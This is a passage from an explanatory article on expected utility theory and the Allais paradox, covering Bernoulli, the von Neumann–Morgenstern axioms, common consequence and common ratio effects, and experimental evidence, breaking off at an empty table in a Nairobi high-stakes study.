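# Expected utility theory and the Allais paradox: why people's choices between gambles break the theory, and what that means for giving AI systems human values

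## What does expected utility theory claim about risky choices?

Expected utility theory describes how a consistent person chooses between options whose outcomes depend on chance. The person assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option, and prefers the option with the larger total. Economists use the theory to analyse insurance, investment and gambling, and many philosophers use it as a standard of sensible choice. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised a set of choices, now called the Allais paradox, in which many people's answers fit no assignment of utilities. Economists, psychologists and philosophers still debate the paradox, which also matters for AI systems that infer people's values from their choices.

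Expected utility theory deals with choices between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a known probability for each. A raffle ticket is a lottery, and so is a sure sum, which has only one outcome. For example, option A pays $3,000 for sure, and option B pays $4,000 with an 80% chance and nothing otherwise.

### From money to utility

Seventeenth-century mathematicians such as Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat assumed that a gamble is worth its expected value (Machina, 1990, *Choice Under Uncertainty*). The expected value is the sum of the gamble's payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. For B it is 0.8 × $4,000 = $3,200, so anyone who follows this rule chooses B over A.

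The Swiss mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli wrote to a fellow mathematician in 1713 about a game that makes the rule look absurd. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if heads comes on the first toss, two if it comes on the second, four if it comes on the third, and so on. The game ends on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ and then pays 2ⁿ⁻¹ ducats, so each possible length of game adds half a ducat to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Yet Nicolas thought any reasonable man would gladly sell his place in the game for twenty ducats.

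In 1738 his cousin Daniel Bernoulli argued, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, that the mistake was to count money instead of what money does for its owner. He imagined a very poor man with a ticket that gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Bernoulli thought the poor man could sensibly sell it for 9,000 ducats, while a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. The ticket is the same for both, so the difference must lie in how much a given gain matters to each. Bernoulli proposed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has, dy = b·dx/x, which makes utility a logarithm of wealth. He then averaged utilities, where his predecessors had averaged ducats. By this method the coin game is worth two ducats to someone who owns nothing, about four to someone who owns a hundred, and about six to someone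 who owns a thousand. Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, had reached a similar answer in 1728 using the square root of money instead of the logarithm, and he valued the game at just under three ducats.

Logarithmic utility does not solve every version of the game. If the prizes grow much faster ($10², $10⁴, $10⁸ and so on), their logarithms double at each step and the expected utility is infinite again, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* shows. The problem cannot arise with a finite set of prizes, which is the case that the central theorem of the modern theory covers.

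Bernoulli gave reasons for thinking that money has diminishing utility, but he left a larger gap by simply adopting the rule that people should average utilities by probability. That rule makes sense only if utilities represent more than a ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If getting wet has utility 0, staying dry with an umbrella to carry has 5, and staying dry without one has 10, then taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the ranking of outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it is better. Anyone who uses the rule therefore needs to explain where the sizes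 of the utilities come from.

### The four axioms

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern supplied the explanation by starting from preferences and deriving the numbers. Write P ≽ Q when a person finds lottery P at least as good as lottery Q, and P ~ Q when she finds them equally good. Write pP + (1 − p)R for a mixture, which gives lottery P with probability p and lottery R otherwise. In the form now usual, the theory places four conditions on preferences:

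- Completeness. For any two lotteries, P ≽ Q or Q ≽ P. The person can compare everything on offer.
- Transitivity. If P ≽ Q and Q ≽ R, then P ≽ R.
- Continuity. If P ≽ Q ≽ R, there is some probability p for which pP + (1 − p)R ~ Q. Some blend of the better and the worse lottery exactly matches the middle one.
- Independence. For any lottery R and any p above zero, P ≽ Q if and only if pP + (1 − p)R ≽ pQ + (1 − p)R. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the person prefers.

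Critics have questioned the first three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), for instance, doubts that a person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Continuity implies that some small enough risk of death is worth running for $10. People take such a risk when they cross a busy street to pick up a dropped $10 bill, though the implication sounds wrong at first.

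The Allais paradox challenges the independence axiom, which a raffle can illustrate. The winner will receive either a bicycle or a weekend away, and each ticket holder must choose one in advance. Every loser gets a box of chocolates. According to the axiom, a person who would rather have the bicycle should choose it however many tickets the organisers sell, and even if they replace the chocolates with wine or with nothing, because the consolation prize is the same whichever prize she chooses.

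Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed this axiom without stating it. Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, found that von Neumann and Morgenstern applied mixing to whole classes of equally good lotteries, which makes sense only if swapping one member of a class for another leaves the value of the mixture unchanged. Jacob Marschak and John Nash were the first to publish the condition explicitly, in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*.

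Expected utility theory is also usually taken to assume that people value a gamble played in stages exactly as they value a one-stage gamble with the same final probabilities. This assumption is called the reduction of compound lotteries. A compound lottery, such as the raffle, is one whose prizes are themselves lotteries or choices between them. Suppose that a fair coin decides whether someone gets to play B or goes home with nothing. She has a 40% chance of $4,000 overall, so the assumption implies that she values this arrangement exactly as she values a plain 40% chance of $4,000. Many modern versions of the theory don't state the assumption separately, because they define a mixture of lotteries by its final probabilities alone, as *How Real is Hypothetical?* (Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) does. It is still a substantive claim about people. Someone could rank staged gambles just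 as the raffle example suggests and still break the independence axiom for one-stage lotteries, because she does not see the two descriptions as the same thing.

### The theorem and why it holds

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for a finite set of outcomes, is that a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

P ≽ Q exactly when EU(P) ≥ EU(Q), where EU(P) = Σ P(x)·u(x).

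Here P(x) is the probability that lottery P gives to outcome x, and the sum runs over all the outcomes.

The proof constructs u by giving the best outcome utility 1 and the worst utility 0. By continuity, each outcome x in between is exactly as good as some lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise, and u(x) is defined as that p. Each outcome of any lottery P can then be replaced with its matching best-worst lottery, and independence guarantees that the result is exactly as good as P. The result is a compound lottery whose final prizes are all either the best outcome or the worst. The reduction assumption makes this equivalent to a single-stage lottery that yields the best outcome with probability Σ P(x)·u(x), which is the expected utility of P. Independence also implies that between two lotteries over only the best and worst outcomes, the person prefers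 the one with the greater chance of the best. She therefore ranks all lotteries by their expected utility.

The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory gives an example with three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and she finds Bangkok exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff with a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 0.75. The theory can then determine her preference between any two lotteries over the three cities. For example, a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam is as good to her as a 37.5% chance of Cardiff (with Amsterdam otherwise), so she must prefer a 40% chance of Cardiff to the coin toss.

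The endpoints 0 and 1 were arbitrary. If we had set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have come out at 4, still three quarters of the way up. If u represents a person's preferences, then so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Utility is therefore like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where the zero and the unit are conventions. We can compare differences in utility (Bangkok is three times as far from Amsterdam as from Cardiff), but a utility of 4 means nothing on its own. We can't use the numbers to compare people, either. Two travellers may share every preference in the example while one finds Cardiff a dream come true and the other finds it merely "the best of a bad lot", as Steele and Stefánsson put it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

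Utility here summarizes a person's preferences. The theorem does not require people to calculate anything before choosing, and it does not equate utility with pleasure or self-interest. For example, a person who prefers giving money away to spending it on herself can satisfy all four axioms.

### Risk aversion

Many people prefer A to B, although B has the higher expected value. That choice alone is no embarrassment to the theory. Take someone whose utility is the square root of the money she wins. For her,

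EU(B) = 0.8 × √4,000 + 0.2 × √0 ≈ 0.8 × 63.25 ≈ 50.6,

while EU(A) = √3,000 ≈ 54.8, so she takes A. Her certainty equivalent for B is the sure sum she finds exactly as good as B, the amount whose square root is 50.6. It comes to $2,560. She would give up $640 of expected value to be rid of the risk.

The square root curve flattens as money increases, which makes her cautious. Machina shows that anyone with such a curve, called concave, always prefers receiving a lottery's expected value for sure to playing the lottery. Economists call such a person risk averse. Someone whose curve steepens is risk loving, and in 1948 the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage used a curve with both kinds of stretch to explain how one person can buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Bernoulli had already worked out an insurance case. A Petersburg merchant has goods worth 10,000 rubles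 at sea, where five ships in a hundred sink, and an insurer asks 800 rubles to cover them. The expected loss is only 500 rubles, but a merchant with logarithmic utility should still pay if the rest of his fortune is less than about 5,043 rubles, and decline if it is more.

In the merchant's case, Bernoulli applied utility to a person's whole fortune, whereas the square root example applied it to the prize alone. If the same square root curve describes the total wealth of someone who already owns $50,000, her certainty equivalent for B rises to about $3,188, so she takes B. The curve is almost straight over a range of $4,000 at that level of wealth, so she behaves nearly as Pascal and Fermat would have advised. The axioms permit either treatment because they don't specify what counts as an outcome.

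Anyone who prefers more money to less, cautious or not, will also prefer a lottery to any other that it first-order stochastically dominates. One lottery dominates another if shifting probability from lower prizes to higher ones turns the second into the first. For example, an 85% chance of $4,000 dominates B. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because B offers a chance of more than $3,000 and a chance of less, so the choice between them depends on the shape of the person's utility curve.

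### The probability triangle

A diagram shows how restrictive independence is. For three fixed prizes, say $0, $3,000 and $4,000, two numbers describe any lottery: the probability of the lowest prize, p₁, and the probability of the highest, p₃. The middle prize has the remaining probability. With p₁ on the horizontal axis and p₃ on the vertical axis, the possible lotteries fill a right-angled triangle. Option A, the sure $3,000, is at the origin. Option B is on the sloping edge, at p₁ = 0.2 and p₃ = 0.8. Moving up or left shifts probability towards better prizes, so it always leads to a lottery that dominates the original.

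An indifference curve in the triangle joins lotteries that a person finds equally good. The independence axiom implies that these curves are straight and parallel. If P ~ Q, then mixing both with Q in any proportion gives pP + (1 − p)Q ~ Q. These mixtures are the points on the line between P and Q, so the whole segment is equally good, which makes the curve straight. If P and Q are each mixed with a third lottery R in the same proportion, the mixtures lie the same fraction of the way from R to P and from R to Q, so the segment joining them has the same slope as the segment from P to Q. Independence implies that these two mixtures are also equally good, so the indifference line through them is parallel to the one through P and Q.

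Setting expected utility, p₁u₁ + (1 − p₁ − p₃)u₂ + p₃u₃, equal to a constant gives straight lines of slope (u₂ − u₁)/(u₃ − u₂), which doesn't depend on the probabilities. For the person with square root utility, the slope is 54.8/(63.2 − 54.8), or about 6.5. She will accept an extra percentage point of risk of getting nothing only if her chance of $4,000 rises by at least about 6.5 points. Someone who cares only about expected value needs a rise of 3 points. Moving from A to B gives a rise of 4 points for each point of added risk, which is enough for the person who cares only about expected value but not for the one with square root utility.

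Machina points out that because all the lines have the same slope, a single indifference line fixes a person's preferences over the entire triangle. Someone who demands more than 4 points for each point of risk near the sure $3,000 must also demand more than 4 everywhere else in the triangle, including the corner where winning anything is unlikely.

### Savage's principle, and two uses of the theory

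Lotteries come with stated probabilities, but elections and investments do not. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) Savage extended the theory to such cases. His options are acts, which yield an outcome for each way the world might turn out, and his axioms yield both a utility function and a probability function that stands for the person's own beliefs. The counterpart of independence is his sure-thing principle. It concerns four acts and an event E:

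| Act | Outcome if E happens | Outcome if E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| f | X | Z |
| g | Y | Z |
| f′ | X | W |
| g′ | Y | W |

Suppose acts f and g differ only if an event E happens, and f′ and g′ differ in the same way. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, a person who finds f at least as good as g must also find f′ at least as good as g′, because the outcome that each pair shares when E fails should not affect the comparison. Savage illustrated this informally with a businessman who would buy a property if the Republican won the coming election and would also buy it if the Democrat won, and so should buy it without waiting for the result. Fishburn and Wakker show that when probabilities are known, the principle amounts to the independence axiom, though by a less direct route than people have sometimes supposed. For acts without stated probabilities, it does not yield expected utility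 without other axioms.

Expected utility theory can serve as a description of how people choose or as a standard for how they ought to choose. Choices that reliably break an axiom are evidence against the description, but they do not by themselves refute the standard, just as common mistakes in addition do not refute arithmetic. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theory's rivals, describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or how to choose suitable means to one's ends. In practice, economists have not kept the two uses separate. Machina observes that the argument for independence is about what it makes sense to choose, yet it did much to persuade economists to adopt expected utility as a description of what people actually do.

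## Which choices contradict it?

Expected utility theory allows any degree of caution, as long as it is consistent across choices. In the Allais paradox, many people are cautious in one choice and bold in another, and no utility function fits both choices. The paradox has two standard versions, one with prizes in the millions and one with prizes of a few thousand dollars.

### The million-dollar choices

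A person first chooses between A* and B*:

- A*: $1 million for sure.
- B*: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million, and a 1% chance of nothing.

She then chooses between C* and D*:

- C*: an 11% chance of $1 million, and otherwise nothing.
- D*: a 10% chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing.

Many people take A*, because they would hate to end up with nothing when they could have had a guaranteed fortune. Many of them also take D*, because a 10% chance feels much like an 11% chance and $5 million is far more than $1 million. Choosing both A* and D* is called the Allais pattern.

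To see why the theory rules it out, set u(0) = 0, which is harmless because the zero of the utility scale is arbitrary. Write u₁ for the utility of $1 million and u₅ for the utility of $5 million. A person who prefers A* to B* must have

u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.89u₁, which simplifies to 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅.

A person who prefers D* to C* must have

0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁.

The two inequalities contradict each other whatever the shape of the utility function, so even extreme risk aversion cannot make both choices consistent with the theory. Under the theory, both choices depend on whether u₅ is more than 1.1 times u₁. Someone whose utility is the square root of the prize has u₁ = 1,000 and u₅ ≈ 2,236, so she should take B* and D*. Someone who hardly cares about the extra $4 million, with u₁ = 100 and u₅ = 105, should take A* and C*. If the ratio is exactly 1.1, she is indifferent within each pair, so she may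 choose A* and D* but does not prefer them. Preferring B* and C* also contradicts the theory, because it reverses both inequalities.

It takes remarkable caution to justify A* at all. With Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, anyone who owns more than about ten cents should choose B*.

A draw from 100 numbered tickets could settle all four options:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
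|---|---|---|---|
| A* | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B* | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C* | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D* | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Savage used a table of this kind in *The Foundations of Statistics*, where he argued that people should revise such choices. On tickets 1 to 11, A* matches C* and B* matches D*. On tickets 12 to 100, the two options in each pair pay the same amount, $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. Savage's sure-thing principle therefore implies that anyone who prefers A* to B* should prefer C* to D*. Someone who shows the Allais pattern prefers A* to B* but D* to C*, so replacing the shared $1 million with nothing reverses her preference. Economists call this the common consequence effect.

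The independence axiom leads to the same verdict. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, introduces an auxiliary gamble, here called G, that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. The four options are then mixtures:

- A* = 0.11($1 million) + 0.89($1 million)
- B* = 0.11G + 0.89($1 million)
- C* = 0.11($1 million) + 0.89(nothing)
- D* = 0.11G + 0.89(nothing)

According to the axiom, a person should prefer A* to B* if and only if she prefers $1 million to G, and she should prefer C* to D* under the same condition. This argument relies on the reduction assumption, which treats B* and its staged version as the same lottery. As Mongin points out, we therefore cannot tell from the choices alone whether a person has broken independence, the reduction assumption or both. The algebra with u₁ and u₅ holds whichever assumption fails, so the person is not maximising expected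 utility over the final probabilities.

### The $3,000 choices

The other version has smaller prizes and simpler gambles. The first choice is between A ($3,000 for sure) and B (an 80% chance of $4,000). The second is between C (a 25% chance of $3,000) and D (a 20% chance of $4,000). The gambles otherwise pay nothing.

With u(0) = 0 again, someone who prefers A to B must have

u($3,000) > 0.8u($4,000).

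Someone who prefers D to C must have

0.20u($4,000) > 0.25u($3,000), or, dividing by 0.25, 0.8u($4,000) > u($3,000).

No utility function allows someone to prefer both A to B and D to C. The person with square root utility, who prefers A to B by about 54.8 to 50.6, must also prefer C to D, because dividing both expected utilities by four gives 13.7 and 12.6. Her risk aversion can justify choosing A, but not choosing D as well.

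C and D are A and B with every winning probability multiplied by 0.25. They offer the same final probabilities as a lottery with a 75% chance of nothing and a 25% chance of getting A or B. Economists call the Allais pattern in such choices the common ratio effect.

### The choices in the probability triangle

The probability triangle, with p₁ on the horizontal axis and p₃ on the vertical axis, shows the same contradiction. Each version of the paradox has its own triangle because the prizes differ.

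| Option | Chance of nothing (p₁) | Chance of the top prize (p₃) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.75 | 0 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| A* | 0 | 0 |
| B* | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| C* | 0.89 | 0 |
| D* | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The line from A to B has a slope of 4. The line from C to D rises 0.20 over a run of 0.05, so its slope is also 4, though it is a quarter as long. In the other triangle, the lines from A* to B* and from C* to D* are equally long, and both have a slope of 10. So each version offers the same trade twice, first from the corner where the middle prize is certain and then near the corner where a person will probably win nothing.

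An expected utility maximiser's indifference lines all have the same slope. If that slope is above 4, she chooses A and C, and if it is below 4, she chooses B and D. Someone who prefers A to B but D to C doesn't fit either case. To move from A to B, she needs more than 4 extra percentage points of chance at the top prize, on average, for each point of added risk. To move from C to D, 4 is more than enough. Her indifference curves therefore cannot all be straight and parallel.

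### How Allais presented his problems

Allais devised the million-dollar problem during a dispute about what it is rational to do. From 12 to 17 May 1952, France's national research centre held a conference on risk in Paris, which Mongin has reconstructed from its proceedings. Savage and the economist Paul Samuelson defended expected utility as a standard of rational choice, and Allais led a small group of French critics. The proceedings don't include the million-dollar problem, although two other critics, Massé and Morlat, presented their own paired choices against independence. Allais seems to have tried his problem on Savage in a conversation outside the sessions, and Savage's answers violated his own theory.

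Allais wrote up his argument that summer and published it the next year as *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque* (Allais, 1953). The article uses the same probabilities as the choices above, with prizes of 100 million and 500 million francs, which were worth about $285,000 and $1.4 million at the exchange rate Savage used (Heukelom, 2014, *A history of the Allais paradox*). It also contains a counterexample that scales down the probabilities of the best outcomes, in a more complicated form than the $3,000 choices.

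Later in 1952 Allais mailed a long questionnaire and gave a shorter version to members of his Paris seminar. He printed the questions in *La psychologie de l'homme rationnel devant le risque* (1953) but published no detailed results until 1979. Of the 101 sets of answers he had selected for analysis, 46% broke expected utility theory on the paradox itself. Allais had chosen people who knew probability well, so ignorance of it is an unlikely explanation. But this figure is a poor guide to how common the pattern is in general because, as Mongin notes, Allais followed no rigorous rule in selecting respondents and did not ask his two groups exactly the same questions.

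### Kahneman and Tversky's surveys

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave the $3,000 choices their standard form and made the paradox widely known as evidence about how people choose. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), they asked students and university staff to make hypothetical choices, mostly with prizes in Israeli pounds. A typical family's net income was then about 3,000 pounds a month. The table gives the share of respondents who chose each option. Any probability not listed is the chance of getting nothing.

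| Respondents | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 2,400 for sure: 82% | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400: 18% |
| 72 | 34% chance of 2,400: 17% | 33% chance of 2,500: 83% |
| 95 | 3,000 for sure: 80% | 80% chance of 4,000: 20% |
| 95 | 25% chance of 3,000: 35% | 20% chance of 4,000: 65% |
| 72 | One-week tour of England for sure: 78% | 50% chance of a three-week tour of England, France and Italy: 22% |
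| 72 | 10% chance of the one-week tour: 33% | 5% chance of the three-week tour: 67% |
| 66 | 90% chance of 3,000: 86% | 45% chance of 6,000: 14% |
| 66 | 0.2% chance of 3,000: 27% | 0.1% chance of 6,000: 73% |

The first two rows are a common consequence problem, in which the second choice replaces a 66% chance of 2,400 with a 66% chance of nothing. The other three pairs are common ratio problems. In all four pairs, most people took the safer option in the first choice and the riskier option in the second.

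We can't tell from these majorities alone how many people contradicted the theory, since different people might have formed each one. Kahneman and Tversky report that 61% of respondents made the majority choice in both of the first two rows. This is slightly puzzling, because if the same 72 people answered both questions, at least 65% must have been in both the 82% and 83% majorities. Either way, most respondents showed the Allais pattern. By the same arithmetic, at least 45% took both A and D in the $3,000 choices.

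Kahneman and Tversky attributed the pattern to what they called the certainty effect, people's tendency to give too much weight to outcomes they consider certain relative to outcomes that are merely probable. On this account, a prize of 3,000 pounds loses more of its appeal when the chance of winning it falls from 100% to 25% than a prize of 4,000 pounds does when the chance falls from 80% to 20%, although both chances are divided by four. Allais gave a similar explanation in *An Outline of My Main Contributions to Economic Science* (1988), where he described the paradox as reflecting a "preference for security in the neighbourhood of certainty".

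The surveys included choices over losses, which help to separate the certainty effect from a simple liking for safety:

| Respondents | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | Lose 3,000 for sure: 8% | 80% chance of losing 4,000: 92% |
| 95 | 25% chance of losing 3,000: 58% | 20% chance of losing 4,000: 42% |
| 66 | 90% chance of losing 3,000: 8% | 45% chance of losing 6,000: 92% |
| 66 | 0.2% chance of losing 3,000: 70% | 0.1% chance of losing 6,000: 30% |

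Here the majorities show the reverse pattern: they gamble in the first choice of each pair and play safer in the second. This is just as inconsistent with the theory, because anyone who prefers the 80% chance of losing 4,000 to the sure loss must have 0.8u(−4,000) > u(−3,000), and the majority choice in the second row requires the opposite. The 58% majority in that row could be due to chance, but the fall from 92% to 42% in the share who gamble is too large for that. If people simply liked safety, they would have accepted the sure loss. The certainty effect fits better, because extra weight on certainty makes a sure gain more attractive and a sure loss more unpleasant.

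The certainty effect does not explain every result in the tables, though. A 90% chance of 3,000 pounds is not certain, yet 86% of respondents preferred it to a 45% chance of 6,000. Most of them switched to the larger prize when the chances fell to 0.2% and 0.1%. The two options have equal expected values in each choice (2,700 pounds in the first and 6 pounds in the second). Kahneman and Tversky's theory allows for this switch by reweighting all probabilities, including those well short of certainty. Mongin also complains that the certainty effect remains an intuitive idea, while the common consequence effect is precisely defined.

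None of the respondents stood to win or lose anything, and later researchers have found the pattern less reliable than it appears from these majorities. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) calls the common consequence effect "fragile".

### How the two effects are related

Researchers have usually treated the two effects as separate findings, but the choices behind them have a common structure. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, illustrate it with three choices:

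1. $27 for sure, or a 90% chance of $35.
2. $27 for sure, or a 9% chance of $35, a 90% chance of $27 and a 1% chance of nothing.
3. A 10% chance of $27, or a 9% chance of $35.

Choices 1 and 3 form a common ratio problem, because dividing the winning probabilities in choice 1 by ten gives choice 3. Choices 2 and 3 form a common consequence problem, because both options in choice 2 include a 90% chance of $27, and replacing that $27 with nothing gives choice 3. Three choices are therefore enough to test both effects.

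This works because the risky option in choice 2 has the same final probabilities as a lottery that gives $27 with probability 0.9 and otherwise gives the gamble from choice 1. B* has the same structure, with an 89% chance of $1 million and an 11% chance of playing G. The missing choice in the million-dollar version is therefore between $1 million for sure and G. Pairing that choice with the one between C* and D* would turn Allais's common consequence problem into a common ratio problem.

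In general, let the sure sum be M, let the gamble pay a larger prize H with probability p, and let r be the factor that scales the probabilities down. The three comparisons are then:

1. u(M) against p·u(H)
2. u(M) against (1 − r)·u(M) + r·p·u(H)
3. r·u(M) against r·p·u(H)

Subtracting (1 − r)·u(M) from both sides of the second comparison turns it into the third, and dividing the third by r gives the first. An expected utility maximiser must therefore choose the same way in all three. In the example, p is 0.9 and r is 0.1. The $3,000 choices have p = 0.8 and r = 0.25, and the million-dollar choices have p = 10/11 and r = 0.11.

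The third pairing, choices 1 and 2, tests whether a person likes or dislikes a blend of the sure sum and the gamble, which determines how far the two effects can differ. Suppose she would give up the safer option only if the larger prize were at least $40 in choice 1, $37 in choice 2 and $33 in choice 3. Measured this way, her common ratio effect is $40 − $33 = $7, and her common consequence effect is $37 − $33 = $4. The $3 difference between the two effects is also the difference between choices 1 and 2, and it reflects her liking for the blend. If she were indifferent to blending, the two effects would be equal. If she liked it enough, she could show a common ratio effect and the reverse of a common consequence effect at the same time.

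Theorists had noticed the connection by 1979, but few experimenters have used it. McGranaghan and colleagues re-examined 48 studies of the two effects. Only ten tested both, and only two deliberately used linked choices to learn how the effects are related.

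## How often do people choose this way, and when?

The Allais pattern is common when researchers ask about hypothetical fortunes, and usually rare when they offer a few real dollars at the same odds. Its frequency also depends on how far apart the prizes are and how the experimenter describes the options. Some designs reliably produce the reverse pattern. Most of the evidence comes from paired choice tests, which compare how many people take the safer option in each of two linked pairs.

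### The record across experiments

Blavatskyy and colleagues judged the Allais paradox fragile based on participants' choices in 81 common consequence experiments from 29 studies. A companion re-analysis of the common ratio effect covers 143 experiments from 39 articles. Each participant in these experiments answered both questions and could choose in four ways: the safer option twice, the riskier option twice, the Allais pattern, or the reverse pattern. An experiment counts as showing the effect if reliably more participants showed the Allais pattern than the reverse.

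| | Common consequence | Common ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' answers to a linked pair | 8,947 | 14,909 |
| Experiments showing the effect | 38 (46.9%) | 85 (59.4%) |
| Experiments showing no clear difference | 27 (33.3%) | 43 (30.1%) |
| Experiments showing the reverse effect | 16 (19.8%) | 15 (10.5%) |

These percentages count experiments, so they don't measure how likely a person is to show the pattern. They also depend on which designs researchers favoured. In two of the experiments that Blavatskyy and colleagues list, the classification doesn't reflect what most participants did. In one, only 4 of 79 Dutch students contradicted expected utility theory, but all four showed the Allais pattern, so the experiment counts in favour of the paradox. In the other, 27% of 44 participants showed the Allais pattern and 25% showed the reverse, so the experiment counts as finding no effect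 even though most participants contradicted the theory.

### How the prizes and odds affect the result

Part of the variation comes from the paired choice test itself, as a valuation task shows. In *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, Weber (2007) gave 174 students at Rutgers University a version of the million-dollar choices with a middle prize of $25,000. A computer adjusted the top prize until each student was indifferent between the safer and the riskier option. On average, the top prize had to reach about $49,000 in the first pair but only about $33,000 in the second.

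Someone with exactly those tipping points who is offered a top prize of $40,000 takes the safer option in the first pair and the riskier one in the second, which is the Allais pattern. With a top prize of $60,000 she takes the riskier option both times, and with $30,000 she takes the safer option both times. Her preferences contradict the theory in all three cases, but only the $40,000 test detects it. A low rate of Allais patterns may therefore mean either that people's preferences fit the theory or that the prizes were in the wrong range to reveal a conflict.

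This helps explain why both effects appear more often when the middle prize is close to the top one. With little extra to win, more people take the sure sum in the first pair, so more people can switch in the second. In an earlier draft covering 83 experiments, Blavatskyy and colleagues estimated that each increase of 0.1 in the ratio of the middle prize to the top prize adds about two percentage points to the share of people who show the Allais pattern. In one of their experiments, they varied only this ratio, using the odds of the million-dollar choices and a real top prize worth about $6, and 202 people answered each version. When the middle prize was a fifth of the top prize, 4% showed the Allais pattern, and when it was nine tenths, 27% did. With hypothetical money, however, the share rose only from 14% to 17%.

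The odds also affect how often people show the Allais pattern. In the million-dollar choices, B* takes 11 percentage points of probability from the middle prize and gives 10 of them to the top prize, so the chances in the second pair look similar. Suppose instead that the riskier option in the first pair gives a 25% chance of the top prize, a 50% chance of the middle prize and a 25% chance of nothing. Replacing the shared 50% chance of the middle prize with nothing makes the second pair a choice between a 50% chance of the middle prize and a 25% chance of the top one, which are much easier to tell apart. In an experiment with these probabilities and a real top prize of about $34, 4% of the 70 participants showed the Allais pattern and 44% showed the reverse. Blavatskyy and colleagues found that the main feature predicting a reversed common consequence effect is an even split, between the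 top prize and nothing, of the probability taken from the middle prize.

The common ratio effect depends strongly on the factor that scales down the probabilities. The median factor across the 143 experiments is 0.25, the same as in the $3,000 choices. Lowering it to 0.01 would add an estimated 13 percentage points to the share of people who show the Allais pattern.

Larger hypothetical prizes make both effects more common, but the results for larger real prizes differ between the two re-analyses. For the common consequence effect, a tenfold increase in the top prize is estimated to raise the frequency of the Allais pattern by about 11 percentage points if the money is real and about 4 if it is hypothetical. In the common ratio data, the Allais pattern is less common when real prizes are larger, largely because more people choose consistently. Neither result is much evidence about how people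 choose when fortunes are at stake. In all but one of the common consequence experiments with real pay, the top prize was worth $108 or less in 2010 dollars.

### Hypothetical millions and real money

Unlike the prizes in a typical laboratory test, those in the million-dollar choices are enormous and nobody receives them. In an experiment with 1,426 members of a representative panel of the Dutch population, the size of the prizes made a large difference, but whether they were paid out made little. Each member answered one of three versions with the same odds. According to figures that Blavatskyy and colleagues compiled, 34% showed the Allais pattern with hypothetical prizes of €1 million and €5 million. The share was 15% with hypothetical prizes of €5 and €25, and 19% when those small prizes were real.

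Two smaller experiments suggest that real money does matter. When the prizes became real, the share of people showing the Allais pattern fell from 35% to 15% in one and from 32% to 8% in the other. But each group had only 20 or 25 people, so the second fall was from eight people to two. The Dutch comparison, with about 500 people in each group, deserves more weight.

The Dutch researchers also ran all three versions with students in a laboratory, where violations of the theory in either direction were about 15 percentage points less frequent than in the panel. Most experiments on the paradox use students, so they may understate how often other people choose inconsistently. Within the panel, people with less education, lower incomes or no job broke the theory more often. Education made no difference when the prizes were in the millions, perhaps because hardly anyone has practice with such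 sums.

The pattern extends beyond a few Western countries. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) asked 4,098 people in 19 countries Kahneman and Tversky's hypothetical questions, with the amounts converted to local currencies. They replicated the original results for 94% of the questions, though the effects were somewhat weaker.

### Raising the stakes a hundredfold in Nairobi

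Many economists have suspected that people would choose consistently if enough money were at stake. Allais expected the opposite, because he thought certainty matters most when the prize is large relative to a person's wealth. Gneezy and colleagues tested this with 955 university students in Nairobi, whose income averaged about 13,800 Kenyan shillings (roughly $110) a month.

The students chose between gambles with the same odds as the million-dollar choices. In the low-stakes version, the middle prize was 100 shillings ($0.80) and the top prize was 500 shillings ($4). In the high-stakes version, both prizes were a hundred times larger, so the top prize of $400 was worth about four months' income. Students in the hypothetical groups chose from both pairs, while each student in the paid groups chose from only one pair and received whatever that choice paid.

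| Stakes and pay | Chose A* over B* | Chose C* over D* | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
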